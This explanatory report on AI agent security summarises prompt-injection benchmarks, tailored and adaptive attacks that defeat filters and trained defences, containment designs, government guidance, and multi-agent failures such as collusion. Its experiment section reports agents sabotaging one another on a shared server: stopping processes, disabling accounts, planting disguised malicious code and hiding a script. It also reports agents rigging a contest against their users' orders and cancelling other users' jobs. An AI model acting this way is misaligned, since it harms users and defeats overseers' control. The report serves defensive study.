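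Many later tests build on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated environments from researchers at ETH Zurich. It began with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, set in an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the planted text sits where a stranger's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Fixed rules then determine whether the attack worked, for example by checking whether money left the account. This avoids the need for a second model as judge, which could make mistakes.

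AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can carry out each planted task when its user requests it directly. Without this check, an agent that lacks the ability to carry out a complicated theft would appear to have resisted the attack.

AgentDojo acknowledges that its original attacks were fairly simple, and because they are public, developers can prepare for them. Real work is also messier than the test. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent that ignores all of them will fail some tasks.

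### Attacks written for the target

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted hijacking in AgentDojo. The strongest standard attack succeeded against the agent 11% of the time.

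CAISI and the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others, so the result would not depend on the details of the tasks used in development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and chat environments without adjustment, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's setup.

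The model stayed the same, and only the effort put into the attacks changed. A low success rate for standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who has studied it.

CAISI also found that an average can hide the cases that matter most. Five of its planted tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but the rates varied widely among them. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was among the more successful attacks and among the most dangerous, because it can make many other attacks possible.

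### What a 1% success rate means

An attacker can often try more than once. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of the results of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that risk at 1%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate of a single attempt to about 0.01%.

Another CAISI experiment shows that real attempts are not independent. When the testers tried each of the five planted tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success. If the attempts had been independent, even a task that worked only 10% of the time would have succeeded at least once in 93% of cases, and the average would have been close to 100%. It stayed lower because a text that fails once against an agent tends to fail again.

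For example, suppose a planted text always works against one agent in 100 and never works against the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but sending it 100 times to the same agent, picked at random, still has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% the formula gives. Any difference of this kind between targets makes the true figure lower than the formula's.

Attackers who learn from their failures, however, raise the figure. They can rewrite the text after each attempt, so the hundredth has a much better chance than the first. They can also buy the same commercial agent and practise on their own copy, so the victim may receive only the final version of the text. A real attacker's chance of success could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

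The expected number of victims, however, is the same whether successful hijackings are independent or clustered. If someone sends a text that works 1% of the time to 10,000 agents, it will hijack 100 of them on average. A success rate that looks small to one user can therefore still be profitable for an attacker who targets many agents.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers report their results in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of new models. Hijacking attempts succeed far less often against the best models in 2026 than they did in early 2025.

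Gray Swan and the UK's AISI tested several of Anthropic's models in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against that model, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. It describes the success rate after 100 attempts as still near zero. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be almost 10%, so here too the outcomes of repeated attempts were probably correlated.

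In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the system they target, had a success rate of 0.41% against coding agents running Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol. The model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, which means about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

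| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | CAISI's tailored attacks | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gray Swan's 19 scenarios, one attempt | About 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gray Swan's 19 scenarios, one attempt | About 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan's 19 scenarios, one attempt | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 0.41% |
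| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. GPT-6 Sol may have faced harder or easier attacks than Mythos Preview, so the table does not show which is safer. The drop in success rates within each of Anthropic's two tests is better evidence of progress, but developers choose which tests to put in their system cards and have a commercial interest in reporting low rates.

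Public competitions test agents against attackers whom the developer did not choose. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one hosted by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. With that many attempts, a single success was likely even against a very resistant model, so the differences in resistance between models are more informative. These differences were large, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Some attacks worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that worked on a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true.

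Attacks still succeed against leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of attacks on long office tasks. PromptArmor believes its benchmark is the only one with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out in late October. The company sells protection against such attacks, but it uses fixed rules to decide whether each attack worked, as AgentDojo does.

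### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Training accounts for part of the fall in success rates. Developers show a model many examples of planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. They also teach it an order of priority, called an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while text from tools has no authority. The developer does this once, and every user benefits without setting anything up.

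A simpler version needs no training. The deployer marks which parts of the input are trustworthy, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. This requires little more than a slightly longer input.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against hijacking and some against jailbreaking, by attacking each with methods adapted to it. In some attacks, a program generated candidate texts, scored the results and improved the best ones over many rounds. More than 500 people also tried to beat the defences by hand in a public contest. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

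Marking the text and repeating the request each held the success rate of AgentDojo's stock attacks to as little as 1%, but attacks adapted to these defenses succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapting the attacks also raised their success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks mostly teaches a model to resist those attacks. They expect better results from training in which the attacks keep improving along with the model.

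The attackers in this study had advantages that a criminal might lack, including plenty of computing power and, in some tests, detailed feedback from the defence. The 90% is therefore an estimate of what a well-equipped attacker can achieve, not of how often an average malicious email succeeds. Many of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke is a Google product, so commercial interest does not explain the result. The study also predates every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some of the newer models have done much better against adaptive attacks.

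This training can also make a model too suspicious. For example, a programmer may want an agent to follow the installation steps on a stranger's web page, which it cannot do if it treats every step as an attack. Tests that report only the attack success rate don't reveal this problem.

### Filters that look for attacks

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling an attack. A deployer can add one without changing the main model. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, and their adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many real ones.

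False alarms are the main drawback of filtering because attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless documents. In 10,000 documents, it will raise about 100 false alarms and usually catch the one attack. Reviewers will soon expect alerts to be false, just as people who see many permission prompts stop reading them.

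Other detectors rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same actions again, the instruction for them probably came from the document, not the user. Adapted attacks still succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The second run also makes every task slower and more expensive.

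A guard model can check the agent's proposed actions instead of the text it reads. *StepGuard* adds this check just before each tool runs, and measures both attack success and completed tasks. Claude Code's automated check works on a similar principle. An action is often easier to judge than a text. For example, sending three firms' prices to one of them looks wrong however the hidden paragraph words the request. But the guard is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

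Deployers can combine several of these defences. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. An attacker who tests texts against both filters will look for one that gets past both, which shrinks or removes the advantage of combining them. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary user's agent meets.

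### Will better models solve the problem?

Some developers think layers of this kind can nearly solve the problem. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that training, probes that examine the input and an intent classifier could together reduce the success of unseen indirect attacks to roughly zero. Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each on Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code's automated check, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

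That result is impressive but does not establish a success rate of zero. Even if the attempts were independent, 720 failures in a row would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Attempts within a scenario were probably not independent, which weakens the evidence. A larger problem is that attackers are not limited to the 72 scenarios tested. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports success rates of 60% to 80% with an attack tailored to the same setup, although from a small number of runs.

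That result fits David C's view that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so deployers should plan to limit the damage. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI said in March 2026 that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (the manipulation of people), and likewise recommended designing systems so that a successful attack can do only limited damage.

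Falling success rates do not contradict this view, because they measure how often particular attacks work, while David C's claim is about whether some attack will always work. Lower rates matter a great deal against a criminal who plants the same text on thousands of web pages, since a fall from 18% to 0.1% removes more than 99% of the victims. They are much less reassuring for a company that an attacker would spend months targeting. Evidence against David C's claim would have to show that skilled attackers with large resources fail even when they know the defences, and no published test has yet shown that.

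### Designs that limit the damage

Deployers can assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and still control what happens next. The most ambitious designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts information from the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against rules about which data may go where.

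At the school, the first model would write a plan to extract a price from each quote, enter it in the spreadsheet and send each firm a standard acknowledgement. The second model would read the PDF with the hidden paragraph. Even if it followed the paragraph's instructions, it could only return a wrong price, because the plan has no step that attaches files. Rewording the paragraph would not help the attacker, because the protection depends on the system's structure rather than the model's judgement.

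This security makes the agent less flexible, because someone has to write the rules and the plan has to exist before the agent reads anything. That suits a request to enter three prices but not a request to "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the right actions depend on what the messages say. The design also doesn't stop false information, so the roofing firm could still trick the school into recording a misleading price. Nasr and colleagues, five of whom also worked on CaMeL, cite it but did not attack it. Its guarantees are easier to check than a filter's, but they apply only to what the rules cover.

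Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, is much older and works with any agent. The business manager could give her agent a folder containing the three quotes instead of her whole mailbox, and let it write replies only as drafts. A hijacker could then reach only those three documents and couldn't send them. However, setting up narrow permissions for each job takes time, and the agent can do less on its own. Many services also offer only broad permissions, such as access to all of a user's mail.

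Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from a hijacking rather than how often the model obeys the attacker, so nobody has a success rate for it comparable to those for filters. For example, a hijacking that would otherwise empty a company's payment account achieves little if the agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed sum.

Another option is to remove one of Willison's three conditions for data theft (private data, untrusted content and outward communication), often by splitting a task between agents. For example, one agent can read the quotes and fill in the spreadsheet without being able to contact anyone, while another sends the acknowledgements without seeing the quotes. The split works only if the first agent passes on something narrow, such as a number, because free text could carry the attacker's instructions to the second. An assistant that reads and answers email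 needs all three conditions, so its deployer has to rely on tight rules about recipients and attachments.

For coding agents, the equivalent is a sandbox that contains no passwords and a short list of websites the agent may contact. wunderwuzzi's main advice is to run Claude Code in isolation and monitor it, rather than rely on its automated check alone. The sandbox also needs testing, because Anthropic and Meta have both had agents reach the internet during tests that were meant to be closed.

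### What governments ask of deployers

The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US adopted much of this thinking in joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US agency, announced on 1 May. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first joint guidance specifically on AI agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises them to consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

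Where an organisation does use agents, the agencies ask it to:

- give each agent its own identity, the minimum permissions for its task, and credentials that expire when the job is done
- keep agents in separate, isolated environments, where they cannot alter their own logs
- filter inputs for planted instructions, and allow only approved tools
- require a person's approval for actions that are costly to get wrong, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network
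- start with little access and autonomy, and expand them only as testing supports it
- record what the agent reads and does, and prepare to reverse its actions.

The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. A hijacked agent could otherwise decide that sending out the quotes was routine. People stop reading frequent prompts, so approval will work best if the organisation keeps it for a few serious actions and uses permissions to block the rest.

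A hypothetical case from the agencies shows why they emphasize permissions so strongly. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent relies on and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Narrow permissions would have contained the attack even if every filter had missed it.

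The guidance has more than 100 recommendations, but the agencies do not estimate how much any of them reduces the risk. Some, such as cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, are realistic for a bank but not for a school. The advice is general and not legally binding. Many current uses already go beyond it because they involve tasks that are not low-risk, such as answering a person's email or changing a company's live software. The agencies accept that their approach will give up some of the benefit of using agents, and recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature.

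## Why is it hard to predict what several agents will do together?

An organisation that followed all the guidance from the five countries' agencies would have good control over its own agents but no control over those of its suppliers, customers and competitors. Some failures arise only when agents interact. Gradient Institute warns that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group, and two very simple pricing programs show why.

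### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91. The head of the laboratory, Michael Eisen, watched the two prices and worked out the rule behind each, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

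Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both rules make sense. Eisen presumes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny amount. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy, but hoped its many good ratings would attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book from someone else, and the 27% markup would cover the cost.

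Suppose an engineer had tested each program against a competitor with a fixed price of $100. The first program would have settled at $99.83 and the second at $127.06, and both would have passed. When the programs react to each other, however, each round multiplies both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

A price that starts at $100 is therefore 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after *n* rounds, or about $18.5 million after 51 rounds and $23.4 million after 52. The real price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97.

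Prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is greater than one and fall if it is less than one. That product depends on both programs, so a tester who had only profnath's program could not have known whether prices would rise or fall. If bordeebook had added only 0.1% instead of 27%, the product would have been about 0.9993 and both prices would have slowly fallen.

A thorough test of either program could have revealed that it had no maximum price. But a maximum would only have limited the damage. With a limit of $500, a $100 book would still have reached $500 in seven rounds, although neither seller had chosen that price.

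This was also an unusually easy case because there were only two programs, their rules never changed, and anyone could see their prices. Eisen could predict the next price to five significant digits.

### Why larger groups are harder to predict

Each agent in a group of *n* can interact with *n* − 1 others, so there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. Testing each of those pairs for one minute would take almost a year.

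Many of those pairs may never meet, but testing the ones that do would still not be enough. If agent A bases its price on B's, B on C's and C on A's, the three form a loop that does not exist between any two of them. The Australian AI Safety Institute notes that the number of states a group can be in grows combinatorially. Even if each of ten agents can be in only five states, the group can be in 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. The same starting point can also lead to different results, so testers have to repeat each test. They need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs.

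Agents also adapt to one another, whereas the booksellers' multipliers stayed the same. The institute imagines a market for insurance or energy in which many customers have shopping agents. One company cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The company raises its price in response to the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which does the same. An earlier test might not have revealed this cycle, because the shopping agents themselves changed the market. In another of the institute's examples, a booking agent passes a test alongside a few others, but six months later it competes with dozens for the same places.

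Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose three agents check every invoice, and each misses a certain kind of fraud 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in 1 of 1,000 cases. If they are copies with the same weakness, all three can miss it in 100 of 1,000. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The institute cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers.

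Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect this problem to persist because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Many agents will probably depend on a small number of models, and a single update to one model could change how all the agents that use it behave.

Groups of programs can also react faster than people can intervene. In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs that reacted to one another contributed to a fall that temporarily removed about $1 trillion from the value of US shares. The crash lasted 15 minutes, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Anyone supervising one of the programs would have had that long to work out that its interaction with the others was part of the problem. The booksellers' programs completed about one round a day, so the price of a $100 book would have taken more than seven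 weeks to pass $20 million, but at one round a second it would have taken less than a minute.

### When nobody sees the whole system

The flash crash at least took place on markets with operators and regulators. Agents from different organisations may interact where there is no operator or regulator. This is the main concern of the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, written by Gradient Institute and released in August 2026. It classifies groups of agents by the rules they share.

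| Setting | Example | Who can stop a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents | A company's IT help desk | The organisation |
| Several organisations agree on rules | An online marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace for what passes between them |
| Agents meet with no common authority | The open internet | Each organisation for its own agents, and nobody for the whole group |

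An organisation in the second or third setting cannot inspect the other side's agents, and its logs cover only its own agents. When something goes wrong, investigators may have to combine records that were not designed to fit together.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse once they involve another organisation. In one of the institute's hypothetical cases, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent negotiates with suppliers' agents for several days. Meanwhile, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. Because the supplier's agent has already accepted the order, the manager can't simply cancel it and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

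Testing agents from different companies together could reveal some of these failures before deployment, but in 2025 SIPRI found no framework that required or enabled AI companies to do this.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal, meaning that they prefer the same outcomes, fail to achieve it together. Two agents each trying to get their own user the last seat on a flight do not have the same goal, because each prefers a different outcome. A simple case of miscoordination is two cars that each follow a sensible rule, one keeping left and the other right. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with models trained on American and Indian rules for giving way to emergency vehicles. These models failed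 to clear a path in 77.5% of cases, compared with 5% for models without this training.

The usual way to prevent correlated failures is to use different models, but different models may also have different conventions. A designer needs agents that make different mistakes but interpret signals in the same way.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome although another was possible that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone has such an assistant, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty, even though each assistant is doing what its user wants.

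SIPRI describes a scenario in which two states use agents for cyber operations, one to attack and the other to defend. Each agent may learn that more aggressive methods work better, and their exchanges could escalate into attacks with serious consequences outside the network.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, usually at someone else's expense. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using programs that adjusted prices according to competitors' prices, past sales and other data. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. The Australian AI Safety Institute, citing the same research group, reports a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations. The margin is only part of the pump price, so drivers'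 bills rose by a much smaller percentage.

Without exchanging messages, each program could learn from experience that competitors match a price cut, which makes the cut pointless, and that they often follow a price rise. An investigator would therefore find no agreement, and the evidence for collusion is indirect. These programs were also not language models, but they are a better warning than the booksellers' programs because the stations profited from the higher prices and had no reason to correct them.

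Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at anticipating one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents get better at pursuing those goals.

They also list seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three failures:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
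|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent has information that another lacks | A seller's agent has data on a car's faults, and the buyer's agent does not |
| Network effects | A small change in one part alters the whole group | An update to a popular model changes thousands of agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour harmful behaviour | Customers keep the agents that bargain most ruthlessly |
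| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions amplify one another | The booksellers' programs |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | A good deal fails because neither side will pay or deliver first |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Each agent does a harmless part of a task that any one of them would refuse |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new ways to attack | A hijacked agent passes an attacker's instructions on to others |

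The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not consider the list complete. Testers can use it to see what to look for, but not to estimate how likely each failure is.

### Markets and networks already manage such problems

Much of this will be familiar to economists and engineers. Power cuts spread through electricity grids, and people have formed cartels and overfished lakes for centuries. Few of these problems have disappeared, but societies usually limit them without predicting what every participant will do. Planes fly safely between countries with separate air traffic control systems because the countries follow common rules. Communities have also preserved shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

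The Australian AI Safety Institute agrees that organisations can extend many existing practices to agents, such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs, preventing the same agent from both proposing and approving a payment, and checking their suppliers. They may not need much more for now. In interviews in 2026, Gradient Institute found that organisations had many agents but rarely designed them to work together. When one agent passed a customer to another, it usually did so only once and passed along the full conversation, which left little room for misunderstanding. Coding agents that create sub-agents were an exception.

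Circuit breakers are among the most useful tools to carry over. A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when some measurement passes a threshold. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too far. Amazon could have suspended any listing whose price doubled within a week. That rule would have stopped the booksellers after three rounds, without anyone needing to know either seller's formula.

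However, thresholds are hard to set. One that is too low interrupts normal business, since the price of a book can double for good reasons, and one that is too high triggers the circuit breaker too late. Agents may also learn to stay just below a threshold, so the institute recommends keeping the exact trigger secret. A circuit breaker for sudden price changes would also probably miss the rise in margins at the German petrol stations, which happened without a crash.

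Rate limits, which restrict how many actions an agent can take in a given time, slow down feedback loops, as do delays between a decision and its execution. But slowing a process helps only if someone is watching. The booksellers' programs changed their prices once a day, and both sellers still let the price pass $20 million. A quota can prevent some failures entirely. For example, restaurants could jointly limit each customer to one reservation an evening.

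Simulation lets testers observe the group before it can do harm. The institute suggests starting with a few agents and a small set of possible actions in a sandbox, then adding more as confidence grows. Testers can also introduce faults, such as a delayed reply or two tools that give contradictory results, and see whether the group recovers or makes the problem worse.

A simulation of the booksellers' programs would have exposed the problem in seconds, but only if the tester had both of them. An organisation that cannot get its competitors' agents has to guess how they work or use copies of its own, which may be more compatible with each other than the real agents would be. Simulating groups of large models is also expensive. Hammond and colleagues suggest replacing them with smaller models trained to imitate them, but the imitation has to be accurate in the unusual situations where groups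 fail.

### What changes when agents use language

A marketplace can easily check whether the one number a pricing program produces is too high, but AI agents can exchange any text, and no simple threshold separates a good message from a harmful one.

The Australian AI Safety Institute illustrates this with a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

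The institute proposes replacing the sentence with a form. If the airport field is empty, the booking agent has to ask. The company can also check a form automatically. But the two sides may still understand its fields differently. One company's agent may enter the date goods leave the warehouse as the "deadline", while the other company's agent reads it as the date they arrive.

Agents negotiating in ordinary language can also bluff, make promises, or claim to have finished work they have not done. A trading program on a stock exchange can only do what the exchange's software allows, such as placing or cancelling an order. But an AI agent in an online marketplace may be able to follow a link or move the conversation to another service, where the marketplace can no longer monitor it. Even reading the messages may not reveal everything the agents communicate, because laboratory tests have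 shown that language models can hide information in text that looks innocent.

Language has advantages too. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can often avoid miscoordination if one announces its plan and the others follow it. An agent built on a language model might recognise that $1.7 million is an absurd price for a biology book, which neither bookseller's program could do. Whether it would then lower the price depends on its instructions and on what it expects its competitor to do.

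The flexibility of language also lets agents work across many services, which makes a failure harder to stop. A stock exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its systems. If a failure spreads through several marketplaces and tool providers, no single operator can halt it everywhere. The institute found no standards body that had brought these operators together to plan a joint shutdown. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped other companies' business to contain a failure.

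## What have experiments with groups of agents found?

Researchers have put groups of language-model agents into simulated workplaces, markets and shared computers to see whether miscoordination, conflict and collusion occur. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers all three problems, using several generations of the company's Claude models.

### Sharing work

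In the simplest experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum where they could divide up the work and review one another's findings, and another agent decided which flaws were real and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

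The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but cooperation explains only part of that. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core code, and roughly half the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at comparable rates. They found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company would gain from using both.

Programmers building one product depend on one another much more than agents searching for flaws do, so Anthropic next asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents submitted each finished change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared version. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus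 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 regularly edited one another's files and still merged most of their work.

Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, even when the agents merged their work smoothly. The share of merged changes shows whether agents got in one another's way, but it doesn't measure the quality of the games.

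Copies of one model also tended to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, which helps one agent get ahead but is useless when all of them do it. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

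Groups can also make worse decisions than a single agent would. In one test, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong candidate, but individual agents also held facts that should have been enough to show the other was better. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human committees often fail this kind of test too, because people discuss what everyone already knows and don't emphasise what only they know.

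### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic based its most troubling experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running on the same model had to convert a Python program on a shared server, each into a different language. At first, none knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

On every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs, disabled their accounts, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One agent running Opus 4.8 gave such a script a harmless name to hide it from the others.

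The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or were never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents reached a truce when they realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. However, agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so even runs that ended in a truce could involve damage.

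Agents could also reach a truce that ignored what their users wanted. In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the other two agents eventually gave up their tasks. This was better than sabotage, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, under a rule that no person had approved.

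The agents could lock one another out only because they had administrator rights on the server. Narrower permissions would have prevented much of the sabotage, whichever model the agents ran on.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

People who share a budget or a calendar usually want different things, but they can often compromise. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this situation with five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, with a team in which each person has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each one 20 times. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings were:

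| What the users share | Measure | One agent each | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged work, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth setting, a group placed a food order or made a booking, and one member had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

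The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The teams improved when the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. Claude teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator.

Agents on the GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Agents on Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a deployer who measured only the group's total output would have rewarded agents for overriding other users.

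At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. In some scenarios, a patient's details arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. The researchers then told the agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

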